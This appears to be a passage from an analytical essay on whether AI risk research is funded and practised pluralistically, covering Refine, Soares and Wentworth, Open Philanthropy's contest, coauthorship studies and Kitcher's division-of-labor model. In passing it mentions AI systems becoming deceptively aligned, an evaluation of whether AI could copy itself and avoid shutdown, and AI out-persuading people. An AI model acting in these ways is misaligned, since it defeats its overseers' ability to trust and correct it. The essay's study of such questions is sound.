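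A rapid rise in test scores does not count against Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis, because they expected AI's abilities to advance faster than its effects. Anthropic's figures are more relevant, because Narayanan and Kapoor say they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems. Claude's growing role in Anthropic's research is some evidence of movement toward that, although people still supervise the work. But Narayanan and Kapoor also say that self-improvement would not lead to superintelligence, because the obstacles to building and using powerful AI lie outside the technology. They should specify how much self-improvement would lead them to give up their thesis, since this is unclear.

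Recent results already cast some doubt on their prediction that AI will not greatly outdo trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Hackenburg and colleagues reported in a June 2026 preprint, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Giving to charity isn't obviously against one's interests, so the prediction may still hold as worded. But they made it because they doubted that human limits leave AI much room to do better at such tasks, and these results suggest there is some room.

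Narayanan and Kapoor are also developing measures of what matters in their theory. Their group is building a public scoreboard for AI agents to warn people when agents reach the abilities needed to transform a particular field. The Berkman Klein Center (2026) reports that they coauthored a proposal to measure an agent's reliability separately from its accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind. On their view, this lag should keep AI out of high-stakes work. If reliability caught up and hospitals and courts still held back from using AI, that would support their claim that the remaining obstacles are human and institutional. If these institutions quickly gave AI important decisions while it was still unreliable, that would count against their account of why diffusion is slow.

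They could make this a proper test by choosing a type of decision, such as treatment decisions that no doctor reviews, and naming the share they don't expect AI to be making by a given date. Agent foundations researchers could fairly ask for that, since others ask the same of them. That would still not satisfy every opponent. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical essay, argues that the important question is whether AI might change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology did, and that can't be answered by counting firms or doctors.

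### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Critics of AI risk research often say, as in the *Nature* editorial that Price criticized, that warnings about extinction draw attention away from the harm AI does now. This is an empirical claim about people, and many who made it had no data, although they objected to speculation by others.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three survey experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 3,000 people in May, half of them British, and 4,800 Americans in June. Each group read five news items about AI causing a catastrophe, its immediate risks, or its benefits, except for a control group, which read nothing. The items were real headlines and opening lines that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the *New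 York Times*, so that differences in style would not affect the results.

Participants then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were, and how serious each would be. The items about catastrophe raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause an existential disaster by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. In the first study, they also raised ratings of its capacity to cause immediate harms, such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs, by 0.18 points, although the distraction claim implies that concern about these harms should have fallen. In the third study, this rise was smaller and not statistically significant after correction for the number of hypotheses tested.

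One result did point toward distraction. In the second study, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After the same correction, the difference just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.051). Hoes and Gilardi then ran a larger third study and found a rise of 0.11 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Their figures imply that the true effect there probably lay between a fall of about 0.2 points and a rise of about 0.4. A small distraction effect is still possible, but a large one is unlikely in this setting. In every group, people thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

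Some readers have overstated what the study shows. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, takes it to show that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes, who called the extinction story "sci-fi doom" when she announced the results, was more careful. She said in the University of Zurich's press release that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present problems.

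Her caution is right, because participants could rate every danger highly at once, while newspaper editors have limited pages and legislatures have limited days. Reading five headlines also differs from being exposed to years of news coverage. The experiments give good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make ordinary people care less about bias or misinformation, but they don't test Thorstad's claim that lobbying about extinction led legislators to neglect deepfake pornography and fraud. A researcher could investigate that claim by comparing what happened to bills on those subjects in states with a public fight over catastrophic AI risk and in similar states without one.

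## Whether the defenders have applied their pluralism evenly

How defenders of speculative AI risk research treat their rivals can't settle whether their argument protects those rivals, because people can apply a sound argument inconsistently. But their conduct matters in practice, because a funder who accepts the pluralist defense will probably ask its supporters to review proposals and recommend applicants. She needs to know whether they support work unlike their own when they get the chance.

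A reader can judge whether the defenders have applied their pluralism evenly by looking at what they wrote, what institutions funded, and who works with whom. An essay shows what its author thinks of other approaches and whether that is consistent with the treatment he asks for his own, but one harsh essay doesn't end anyone's research. Grants and prizes have more effect on which approaches survive, though a prize may be a tiny part of an institution's budget. Publication records cover thousands of researchers, most of whom have never expressed a view on pluralism, and can't show why two people never wrote a paper together.

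She should also check that the person she is judging has used the pluralist defense. Shimi has used it at length, and Altair says he is glad that other people do very different work. Many other supporters of agent foundations have never claimed to be pluralists, and they say openly which problem they think matters.

### Refine

In 2022 Shimi had a chance to practice what he recommended when he ran Refine, a three-month program at Conjecture for potential conceptual alignment researchers. He thought existing programs taught newcomers to see the problem as their mentors saw it, so Refine's five participants worked with a generalist, Shimi himself, instead of a specialist. They spent two weeks studying the history and philosophy of science and how alignment research produces knowledge, then ten weeks proposing ideas, discussing them with him, and developing or dropping them.

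Refine was meant to produce researchers with radically different agendas of their own. In *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022), Shimi reported that none of the five participants met that target. Two were pursuing their own ideas, but these were not radically different from established approaches. A third was still working out an idea, a fourth had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and the fifth wanted more training before working on alignment.

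He gave three reasons. He had advertised on websites and chat groups for effective altruists and rationalists, so the applicants were alike in many ways and he was never going to get a linguist or a sociologist. He also thought he should have selected more strictly for people ready to do independent research, and should have had them start by looking for holes in existing models of alignment. Only the first reason is about pluralism, but it would have kept linguists out even if he had fixed the other two problems.

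Refine is poor evidence of bad faith. The program did not turn the linguist away, none of its participants was British or American, and only two already knew the field well. The participants published about 25 posts, and all of them said they would highly recommend the program. Shimi also published figures on the program's failure, which few program directors do.

It is better evidence of how hard pluralism is to practice, even for someone who believes in it. Shimi assumed that anyone who applied would understand alignment well enough to care about it, and he asked established alignment researchers to judge the results. A sociologist who thought the problem was misdescribed would have had to join a program devoted to that problem and then impress people who accepted it. Shimi's essays on pluralism don't extend it to such critics either. Five people in one program can't show much more than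 this, though Shimi says that PIBBSS, a fellowship that recruits from other disciplines, also had trouble attracting social scientists.

Shimi decided not to run Refine again, partly because other programs were doing some of the same work. He had also come to doubt the goal of creating new researchers, which he thought left the hardest questions to the next generation. He thought his own team at Conjecture had a promising way to tackle them now. That is a reasonable choice for one person, but anyone who has a promising idea and believes time is short can reason the same way, so a field full of such people will do little to produce rivals.

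### Soares and Wentworth on their colleagues

Soares's *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022) discusses about a dozen plans for making AI safe. The hard bit is the "sharp left turn", when an AI system's abilities begin to work far outside the situations it was trained for but its good behavior does not. He thinks most of the plans would not solve this problem even if they succeeded on their own terms. For example, he thinks training AI to tell the truth would be useful, but that nobody knows how to make truthfulness, or any other goal, survive the turn.

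Soares invented most of the dialogue in which his colleagues defend their plans, and he had shown the dialogues to only a few of them. He candidly apologized for probably misrepresenting them, but inventing opponents' replies is a weak way to engage with their views.

His view is more tolerant than his title suggests. He calls everyone he criticizes commendable, and thinks it is good that some people are trying to find a way around the hard problem. He expects Wentworth's research to fail but welcomes it because it addresses the right problem. If two hundred people were pursuing a hundred largely independent agendas of that kind, he would start to think the odds were in humanity's favor. He also criticizes his own side. He expects that the kind of theoretical research MIRI supports would need a century, at the past decade's rate of progress, to produce an adequate understanding of minds.

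Like Shimi, Soares wants many approaches to one problem. He isn't applying the pluralist defense inconsistently, because he rejects its first premise, that nobody knows which approach will succeed. He says he can see where the difficulty lies and that most of his colleagues are looking elsewhere. A funder would be inconsistent if they paid for agent foundations because nobody knows what will work, then turned down everything else because Soares says it won't.

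One commenter on the Alignment Forum, where many of these researchers publish, accused MIRI of a double standard. The commenter wrote that people who work with existing systems usually explain how their research could succeed, while MIRI's researchers predict, without explaining why, that it will fail. The criticism is partly fair in the case of Soares, who says he is summarizing his views and not providing full arguments for them.

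Wentworth was much harsher two years later in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), which compares most alignment researchers to the drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see. He illustrates how this could happen with two imaginary newcomers. Alice works on a hard problem for a few months, correctly realizes that she is getting nowhere, and moves into policy. Bob works on an easy problem and has results to show, so he stays and funders keep paying him. As this repeats, people like Bob come to make up most of the field.

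The mechanism is plausible, and it should worry anyone who demands early results. But Wentworth admits that it would work the same way if Bob's problem were the right one. It explains how a field could drift toward easy problems, but it doesn't show that this field has. Wentworth takes the drift as given and refers doubters to earlier essays, including Soares's. He also treats researchers' reasons for choosing easier problems as rationalizations, and tells them they are not his intended audience. This is worse than Soares's invented dialogues by the standard of answering one's best critics where they will see the answer.

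His remedy is to recruit people with roughly the ability and training of a physics postdoc and let them form a mostly separate community. Chang's tolerant pluralism would permit that, but the separation would make it harder for the two communities to learn from each other's results, which is the main benefit Feyerabend expected from rivals.

Some other supporters of theoretical work disagreed with Wentworth. He had praised ILIAD, a conference on the theory of alignment, as a rare gathering of people who could make progress on the hard problems. One of its organizers replied that blanket dismissals seemed silly, and defended several kinds of mainstream research, such as having AI systems debate each other so that people can judge their answers. A later reviewer thought much of what Wentworth called streetlighting was a sensible preference for solvable problems. Another reviewer liked the essay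 but doubted that alignment should be a field for solving one given problem, and wanted it to develop a deep scientific understanding instead.

Agent foundations has also been dismissed wholesale. A commenter on *The Field of AI Alignment* wrote that many people concluded every approach of that kind was doomed when MIRI, which had started the program, essentially declared defeat. A pluralist should object to this inference as much as to Wentworth's, since one group's failure is limited evidence about what others might do with the same idea.

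### How scholars received Cremer and Kemp's criticism

Both essays are criticism within the field. Cremer's account of publishing *Democratising Risk* with Kemp is about how the field treats people who criticize its leaders. She wrote that it was the most emotionally draining paper they had ever written and they had lost friends, collaborators and mentors over it. The published version was the twenty-eighth, and more than twenty people had reviewed the paper. She and Kemp had chosen about half of the reviewers because they expected them to be skeptical.

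Some reviewers judged the paper on its arguments and improved it. Others told Cremer and Kemp that the field already welcomed criticism and that the dominant approach the paper described didn't exist. According to Cremer, the same people then tried to stop the paper from being published, mostly because they feared offending major funders. Senior scholars told her privately that she, Kemp and their institutions could lose funding if the two of them criticized central figures.

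Cremer also complained that reviewers had demanded far more proof from the paper than the field demanded from ideas it liked. Her example was "differential technological development", the proposal to speed up protective technologies and slow down dangerous ones, which she said the field had adopted with almost no peer-reviewed research behind it. If she is right, the field failed the symmetry test, because it demanded evidence from a critic that it did not demand for its own speculative ideas.

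Her account is one side of a dispute, and the reviewers she describes are anonymous. She said she didn't know whether the fears about funding were justified. But even mistaken fears can do harm, because critics who expect to lose their grants may stay silent. Her complaint is about the study of existential risk as a whole, not agent foundations researchers in particular.

William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, replied the same day that it pained him to hear this. He said he would be excited to fund serious criticism of effective altruism or longtermism, and asked people to send him suggestions. Other readers praised this generous offer, but it left critics dependent on the goodwill of someone they might want to criticize, which was part of Cremer's complaint. She wanted the movement to break up its largest funding bodies, protect whistleblowers, and give more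 people a say in how it distributed money.

### Prizes for changing a funder's mind

Two large funders of AI risk research offered money to people who could show that the funders were wrong. In 2022 the Future Fund announced a competition to challenge its basic assumptions about AI. Open Philanthropy (2022) welcomed the competition and announced a similar contest for 2023. The Future Fund's money came from the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. When FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, the competition collapsed, so the offer shows only what the Future Fund intended.

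Open Philanthropy (2023) called its contest the successor to that competition, with much smaller prizes, and hoped it would encourage people who had begun entries for the Future Fund to publish them. The contest received 135 submissions. Six winners shared $225,000 (Schukraft, 2023, *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*).

Open Philanthropy gave one of the two first prizes, worth $50,000 each, to the economists Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow, who argued that investors do not expect transformative AI within thirty years. If investors thought AI would soon make everyone either very rich or dead, they would have less reason to save, and long-term interest rates would be higher. The other first prize went to Quintin Pope for arguing that human evolution provides no evidence for a sharp left turn, the idea at the center of Soares's essay.

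David Wheaton won $37,500 for arguing that AI systems have less than a 1 percent chance of becoming deceptively aligned by default, that is, of pretending to share their developers' goals. Zach Freitas-Groff won the same amount for estimating the chance of an AI takeover from classes of past events, a method that Narayanan and Kapoor reject. The $25,000 prizes went to Michael Cohen, who argued that AI trained to imitate people is probably existentially safe, and to Alex Bates, who argued that forecasts of AI risk change when forecasters properly account for their uncertainty at each step.

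Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, gave a separate $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for the 2022 tournament. In that tournament, superforecasters rated the risk of extinction from AI far lower than AI experts did. Schukraft called the results the best recent challenge to the foundation's view of AI. He also wrote that the contest's judges sometimes rewarded a clear argument for a conclusion they rejected, which suggests that the foundation wanted more than praise.

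The contest treated different answers fairly, but its choice of questions was unfairly narrow: when transformative AI might arrive and how likely it was to cause a catastrophe. A skeptic about either could win, but someone who thought discrimination or working conditions mattered more could not enter that argument. Prizes also reward finished work, so they do little for a critic who needs two years' salary to develop an alternative.

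The two awards also came to only $300,000, a tiny fraction of what Open Philanthropy had already granted for work on AI risk. Its December 2022 recommendation of $6.3 million over three years for the Forecasting Research Institute is a better sign of commitment, although not all of the institute's research challenges anyone's views. Schukraft did not say whether any of the winners had changed the foundation's estimates or its grants.

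### Putting opponents to work together

A funder can also support opponents by paying them to investigate a disagreement together, which researchers call adversarial collaboration. In 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute reported on one with 22 participants. The half who were worried about AI gave a median estimate of about 20 percent for the chance that it would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The skeptics, mostly superforecasters, gave a median of about 0.12 percent.

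The participants looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds about the long-term risk. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. But the participants expected even this question to narrow the twenty-percentage-point gap between the two groups by only about one point. Neither group moved much toward the other during the project. The groups were much closer about the next thousand years. The skeptics saw about a 30 percent chance that AI would do humanity severe harm in that time, and the worried group saw a 40 percent chance.

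This is a good example of treating rivals as equals. Both sides helped choose the tests, and they found that much of their disagreement was about how soon the harm might come. The example also suggests that pluralism may not produce agreement quickly. If the best available evidence over several years would barely change either group's views, a funder who supports both should expect to keep doing so.

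The two camps that dominate this debate reached some agreement in November 2025, when Kokotajlo and two of his *AI 2027* co-authors published a joint statement with Narayanan and Kapoor in the magazine *Asterisk*. They agreed that AI would be at least as important as the internet, that alignment was unsolved, and that people should not let AI systems control critical infrastructure. They also agreed that AI able to do nearly everything people can do would not be a normal technology if it arrived in the near future. They still disagreed about whether it would arrive that soon.

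Five people can't commit two research communities to a position, and these five chose points they expected to agree on. But the statement is closer to what Chang calls interactive pluralism than anything in Soares's or Wentworth's essays, because each side had to find wording the other would sign.

### Who writes papers with whom

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) studies ordinary researchers rather than the people who like to argue in public through essays and joint statements. Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at twelve conferences on machine learning, language processing, and AI ethics and security. They searched these papers for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to remove irrelevant results, which left 6,442 papers on safety or ethics.

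They classified a paper as pure safety if it contained only safety keywords, pure ethics if it contained only ethics keywords, and mixed otherwise. The two pure groups were almost the same size, and fewer than one paper in ten was mixed. They then classified the authors the same way and studied the 4,564 who had written at least two of these papers.

Their headline result is that 83.1 percent of collaborations stayed within safety or within ethics. The separate figures were 73.5 percent for safety researchers and 68.2 percent for ethics researchers. These numbers are consistent only if the first one leaves out mixed authors, who made up 51 percent of the network. For each collaboration between a safety specialist and an ethics specialist, there were about 2.8 between two safety specialists and 2.1 between two ethics specialists, so 4.9 out of every 5.9 collaborations between specialists,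 or 83 percent, stayed within one field. If the specialists had chosen one another at random, the figure would have been about half.

So specialists in both camps do prefer to collaborate with their own side, and to about the same degree. But Roytburg and Miller's claim that over four-fifths of all collaborations stay within one camp is misleading, because half the researchers are mixed and belong to neither. It is hard to say how much these researchers bridge the divide, since a single keyword from the other list was enough to classify someone as mixed.

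Roytburg and Miller also traced chains of coauthors, in which each person had written a paper with the next. The table shows how often a chain of a given length or shorter connected two authors.

| Longest chain allowed | Two safety authors | Two ethics authors | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 steps | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 steps | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

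Over five steps, a safety author and an ethics author had a 16.9 percent chance of being connected, compared with 21.5 percent if the labels had made no difference. Two ethics authors were even less likely to be connected. Ethics researchers therefore appear to be loosely connected to everyone, not just to safety researchers.

Roytburg and Miller also conclude that contact between the fields depends on very few people. The best-connected 1 percent of authors lay on 58 percent of the shortest co-authorship chains between safety and ethics, but the figure was still 52.9 percent after the field labels were shuffled at random. Most of the concentration therefore arises because a few people write papers with many others, and it would probably appear if one divided the same authors by a trait unrelated to their research.

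None of this is direct evidence about the pluralist defense. The safety keywords include "jailbreaking", "guardrails" and "interpretability", so many of the safety papers are about the faults of current chatbots. Roytburg and Miller also left out forums, where most work on agent foundations appears. Researchers may also read and use work by people they never coauthor with. The study does show that if a funder asks safety specialists to recommend people, they are likely to name other safety specialists.

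### Which methods researchers respect

Pluralism about methods is harder to see in publication records, so for *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 people who work on AI safety or ethics and interviewed 17 of them. They asked what participants thought of human research, which means collecting data directly from people through interviews, experiments or fieldwork.

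Researchers in every discipline thought that research with human subjects deserved a larger place in their field than it had. Bo and colleagues described four risks, including human extinction and the loss of people's skills, and asked how useful various methods would be for studying each. Sociotechnical researchers, who study AI together with the society around it, rated methods with human subjects 0.74 points higher than methods without them, such as automated tests. The gap was 0.32 points smaller among technical researchers. Both groups favored human methods less when the risk lay in the future. On these estimates, technical researchers would rate the two kinds of method about equally useful for studying extinction.

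Technical researchers also collaborated less across disciplines than sociotechnical and governance researchers did. But lack of time and funding were bigger obstacles to human research than prejudice. On a scale from 0 to 4, participants gave lack of time an average rating of 2.6, lack of funding 2.3, and a personal preference not to do such work 1.3. One interviewee needed about $300,000 for a study of how people interact with AI and couldn't do it after losing a grant. Another estimated that a computational paper costs less than $1,000.

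A few interviews reveal attitudes that an average would hide. Several junior researchers had advisers who discouraged work with human subjects. One theorist avoided such work because she feared colleagues would say she was there only because she was a woman. Most participants came from a conference that tries to bring safety and ethics researchers together, and 77 of the 93 identified with more than one research area, so divisions in the wider field may well be deeper.

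Most of the technical researchers in this survey do not prove theorems about idealized agents, but some of the interviewees' complaints resemble Wentworth's complaint that funders reward whatever is easy to measure. One interviewee, a technical researcher in industry, objected to colleagues' obsession with a single arbitrary score. A field that respects only fast, cheap, quantitative results will neglect both sociologists and agent foundations researchers. This gives the two groups a reason to support each other, though neither seems to have used it.

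### Whether the rivals make room for speculative work

The same question applies to people who reject speculative AI risk research. Narayanan and Kapoor are fairly even-handed. They accept academic forecasting of extinction, want funders to compromise between the camps, and signed a statement that alignment is unsolved. Since they agree that the problem is unsolved, they have little reason to object when others work on it, though they need not accept agent foundations as the way to solve it.

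AI ethics researchers vary more. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, as Bo and colleagues summarize them, distinguish four ways safety and ethics researchers deal with one another: radical confrontation, disengagement, compartmentalized coexistence, and critical bridging. Lazar and Nelson are close to bridging, because they want to broaden safety research rather than end it. Gebru and Torres are closer to confrontation. They want developers to stop trying to build AGI, and if developers did stop, a theory meant to prepare for AGI would have little purpose.

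This leaves almost no room for agent foundations, but it isn't hypocritical, because Gebru and Torres don't argue that nobody knows which approach is right. Like Soares, they are confident that they have found the real problem and that most of the money is going elsewhere. An ethics researcher would be inconsistent if she asked a safety conference to admit her methods because a complex field needs many perspectives, then voted to exclude theorists because their subject is speculative.

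The two kinds of exclusion don't have equal effects at present. One governance researcher told Bo and colleagues that the safety groups had "money and presence" at the conference where most of the study's participants were recruited. If so, a safety researcher who advises a large foundation can do more to keep a rival out than an ethics researcher can. At a university department or public agency where ethics researchers make the appointments, they would have the advantage and, with it, the duty to make room for their rivals.

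## What a consistent policy would require

Tolerating other approaches is easy in this debate. An agent foundations researcher who proves theorems loses nothing when someone else studies how fast hospitals adopt AI, and vice versa. But the two may apply for the same grant or try to recruit the same student. A funder who accepts the pluralist defense and means to apply it evenly still has to decide how many people should work on each approach, and she can't determine that from the advice to let many approaches compete.

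### Dividing ten researchers

The philosopher Philip Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, offered a way to calculate how a community should divide its researchers among rival methods. He imagined chemists trying to find the structure of an important molecule, either by studying X-ray photographs of it or by guessing and building models. They all agree that the photographs are more likely to work, so they all use them. But only model building would have worked, so they never find the structure. Each chemist chose sensibly, but the community did badly because nobody tried the second-best method.

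Kitcher thinks it is too quick to answer that the chemists should believe in the better method while some of them pursue the other. Someone who only wants to find the truth for herself has no reason to spend years on an idea she thinks is probably false. Doing so makes sense only if she sees herself as part of a community and cares whether it succeeds.

Suppose a funder has ten researchers and two methods for making AI safe, of which at most one can work. If n researchers use a method, they succeed with probability

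a(1 − e^(−0.3n))

where a is the chance that the method would succeed with unlimited effort. One researcher realizes about 26 percent of that chance, four realize 70 percent and ten realize 95 percent, so each extra person adds less than the one before. Let a be 0.6 for the first method and 0.3 for the second.

If all ten people use the first method, their chance of success is 0.570. If six use the first and four use the second, it is 0.710, the most any whole-number split can achieve. Moving those four people lowers the first method's chance of success by only 0.07, while their work on the second adds 0.21 to the overall chance.

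The funder may not have to assign everyone herself. Kitcher pointed out that ambitious people will partly divide themselves between methods if there is a prize for success and everyone who used the winning method has an equal chance of getting it. Some will choose a less promising method because it has fewer competitors. In this example they would settle at eight and two, which gives a 0.681 chance of success. But Kitcher assumes everyone can recognize a correct answer. Chemists usually can, but agent foundations researchers might argue for years over whether a definition of agency deserves the prize.

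Now suppose someone proposes a third method. If researchers can divide their time, it earns a share when

a₃ > √(a₁ × a₂) × e^(−0.3N/2)

where N is the number of researchers. With ten researchers, the bar is about 0.095. If each person has to work full-time on one method, the bar rises to about 0.122, and no third method can reach it here, because the first two already account for 0.9 of the probability. So the calculation supports serious rivals but gives no support to an idea with one chance in a thousand.

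However, the bar falls quickly as the field grows. It is about 0.02 with twenty researchers and below 0.001 with forty-one, because extra people can then add almost nothing to the leading methods. A funder would still be wrong to pay for fringe claims just because her field is crowded. That would treat the number of researchers as fixed, which Kitcher himself calls unreasonable. The forty-first researcher could move to another field, so the fringe claim has to be a better use of his time than anything he could do there.

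### Who estimates the chances

The calculation requires a value for a, which is what the disputants disagree about most. A supporter who gives agent foundations a 0.3 chance of success, and the leading alternative 0.6, would assign agent foundations four of the ten researchers. A critic who agrees about the alternative but gives agent foundations a chance of only 0.01 would assign it nobody, because he would need to put that chance at 0.04 or more to move even one researcher.

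Disagreement does less harm when it is about which of two good methods is better. The table shows the chances of success estimated by two reviewers who favor different methods.

| Researchers on the first and second methods | Reviewer who estimates 0.6 and 0.3 | Reviewer who estimates 0.3 and 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 0.570 | 0.285 |
| 8 and 2 | 0.681 | 0.543 |
| 6 and 4 | 0.710 | 0.670 |
| 5 and 5 | 0.699 | 0.699 |
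| 4 and 6 | 0.670 | 0.710 |

By each reviewer's own estimates, an even split is only about one percentage point worse than the split that reviewer would choose, and it limits the loss if the funder has listened to the wrong one. But the funder still has to decide whose estimates to ask for. If she consults everyone who writes to her, a crank who gives his own theory a chance of 0.9 will win researchers for it. If she consults only alignment researchers, the people estimating their rivals' chances will mostly have rejected those rivals' views already.

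Kitcher admits that nobody has exact probabilities, but he thinks scientists often have a rough sense that too many or too few people are using a method. Shaw (2018) is more skeptical, arguing in *Feyerabend's well-ordered science* that people find out what an idea is worth only by working on it. Research on the radiation from hot objects counted as quantum physics in 1910. It later turned out to matter for understanding the greenhouse effect, but nobody looking for useful climate research in 1910 could have known to fund it.

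This objection is strong against fine distinctions between promising ideas but weaker against rough distinctions, since a reviewer who can't say whether *a* is 0.2 or 0.4 may still see that a proposal contradicts itself.

Shaw allows that predictions can justify some funding when a problem is urgent. But if defenders of agent foundations ask for a larger share of funding because time is short, they are predicting that their research will deliver something in time. They can't also say that nobody can predict which approach will succeed.

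The calculation also assumes that all ten researchers want the same thing. That is reasonable for two ways of aligning AI, but the normal technology view is a different theory of whether anyone needs to solve that problem in advance. Kitcher has a second calculation for theories. Suppose exactly one of two theories is true, with probabilities q₁ and q₂. If everyone develops the first, the community gains u₁ if it is true and loses u₁ if it is false. If they divide, they may find out which is true, which is worth a smaller amount, u₂. Let p be the chance that the true theory overcomes its difficulties when enough people work on it. Dividing is better when

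p × u₂ > (q₁ − q₂) × u₁

Suppose p is one-half and u₂ is half of u₁. A funder should then divide her researchers if she thinks the odds are 60 to 40, but not if she thinks they are 70 to 30. A theory with one chance in a thousand would almost never get a share of the researchers.

AI ethics framings fit neither calculation well, because their proponents often want to prevent a different harm. A funder has to decide how much that harm matters to her, and she can't do that by estimating anyone's chances of success.

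### Keeping alternatives for long enough

Researchers can also abandon a good alternative too soon. In the early twentieth century, doctors had two explanations for stomach ulcers, excess acid and bacteria. In 1954 a prominent gastroenterologist named Palmer studied tissue from more than a thousand patients, reported no bacteria living in the stomach, and attributed earlier sightings to contamination. Nearly everyone dropped the bacterial explanation. Palmer seems to have worked honestly, but he used a stain that shows the relevant bacterium poorly. A Greek doctor, John Lykoudis, began treating ulcers with antibiotics in 1958, but he could not get his results published, and the authorities eventually fined him. Robin Warren saw the bacterium in 1979, and in 2005 he and Barry Marshall won a Nobel Prize for discovering that it is the main cause of ulcers.

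Philosophers have simulated communities in this position. Each simulated researcher uses whichever method she currently thinks is better, and learns from her own results and those of the colleagues she is connected to. When everyone sees all the results, a run of bad luck can persuade the whole group to drop the better method. The group then gets no new results from that method that could reveal the mistake. Groups that share less make this mistake less often, and so do well-connected groups whose members are stubborn. But if researchers are both stubborn and poorly connected, their disagreement may never end. The groups that do best keep their alternatives long enough to test them properly and then give up the worse ones.

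Agent foundations researchers and their critics are at some risk of the bad combination, because they hold firm opinions and mostly publish in different places.

This doesn't mean a funder should discourage people from sharing results or reward obstinacy. Slower communication delays useful discoveries as well as mistakes. It helps mainly when a problem is hard, and a funder may not know how hard her problem is. In simulations, corporate secrecy and prejudice against some researchers can also keep ideas from being abandoned, but they harm other people. Companies can also exploit disagreement. Tobacco companies paid for research on asbestos to create doubt about whether smoking was a main cause of lung disease. An AI company could similarly pay for honest research by skeptics to make a danger look more doubtful than it is.

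A funder can avoid most of this by letting everyone share results freely and paying a few researchers to continue with the less popular approach. Those researchers are less likely to discover anything and may damage their careers, so the funder should give them longer grants than she gives researchers who follow the majority.

### Rules for sharing out the money

In a partial lottery, reviewers remove the weakest proposals and the funder chooses at least some of the winners at random. The Volkswagen Foundation, a large private funder in Germany, began using one in 2017. A panel picked the strongest proposals for half of the money, and the foundation drew the other winners from those that remained (Research Professional News, *As more funders experiment with awarding grants by lottery*). *Mavericks and Lotteries* (Avin, 2018) describes two funding streams in New Zealand that also use lotteries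 to encourage novel ideas.

Part of the evidence for lotteries comes from a simulation in Avin's *Centralised Funding and Epistemic Exploration*, in which a funding body supports researchers as they explore a landscape of possible projects. Random allocation did significantly better than peer review when the landscape was large. This favors a lottery if AI safety is a large and mostly unexplored subject, but Avin (2018) acknowledges in *Policy Considerations for Random Allocation of Research Funds* that such models are fairly abstract.

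A lottery gives equal chances to applications, not to views. If ninety of a hundred eligible applications come from people who expect superintelligence soon, about nine in ten winners will expect it too. The camp with more members and more time to write proposals will keep most of the money.

Shaw thinks a follower of Feyerabend would use a lottery in which reviewers make fewer judgments. They would remove only the cranks, and everyone else would have an equal chance. Some critics of lotteries reply that reviewers will wrongly reject the proposals just below any cutoff, so the funder should admit those too, then the ones just below them, and so on until every proposal is in. Shaw expects few proposals to be that close to the cutoff, but there may be more now that a chatbot can make a crank's proposal look like a scholar's.

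Shaw would fund established programs separately, because tenacity requires steady money and few people win a lottery several times in a row. He relies on the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who noticed that research tends to become more expensive and less rewarding as a subject matures. Peirce's example was William Wollaston, an early chemist who used a few test tubes on a tea tray to make major discoveries that a thousand later chemists with elaborate equipment could not match. A funder can therefore start many programs cheaply and decide at each funding cycle whether to continue them. When a program's returns decline, Shaw would slow it down rather than end it. He says his proposal needs more work before anyone could use it.

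Agent foundations is cheap to start because theorists need little equipment. But MIRI was supporting this kind of research well over a decade ago, so the field's supporters can't keep applying for funding as if it were new. If the field follows the pattern Peirce described, many of the easier discoveries should already have appeared.

Neither kind of lottery guarantees that a funder will support anyone who disagrees with her. She could guarantee it by reserving part of her budget, perhaps a tenth, for work that contradicts the assumptions behind the rest. A foundation concerned with superintelligence would spend its tenth on rivals and critics, and one concerned with present harms would spend it on speculative research. But she would still choose who counts as a dissenter and may prefer mild ones, which is one reason the *Statement* favors spreading the power to fund research.

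Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has done something like this on a small scale. It awarded $225,000 in its 2023 essay contest and recommended $6.3 million for the Forecasting Research Institute. Together, these amounts equal about 3 percent of the $196 million it had granted for work on AI risk by the end of 2021. The comparison is rough because the figures cover different years, not all of the institute's work challenges the foundation, and some of the foundation's other grants may have supported skeptics.

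Fixed-term protection addresses when to stop. The funder exempts a program from showing results for, say, three years, then reviews it, taking into account how many people worked on it. Suppose the method with a = 0.3 has produced nothing by the review. If ten people worked on it, the chance that it can work at all falls to 0.02. If one person did, it falls only to 0.24, because one person would probably have failed even with a good method. Neglected programs therefore deserve more patience than well-funded ones that have produced equally little, but this reason for patience weakens as their funding grows.

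If six people on the first method and four on the second have all failed, the two methods have nearly equal chances of working, at 0.34 and 0.31. The chance that neither can work rises from 0.10 to 0.35. So the funder has less reason to prefer her original favorite and more reason to look for a third method.

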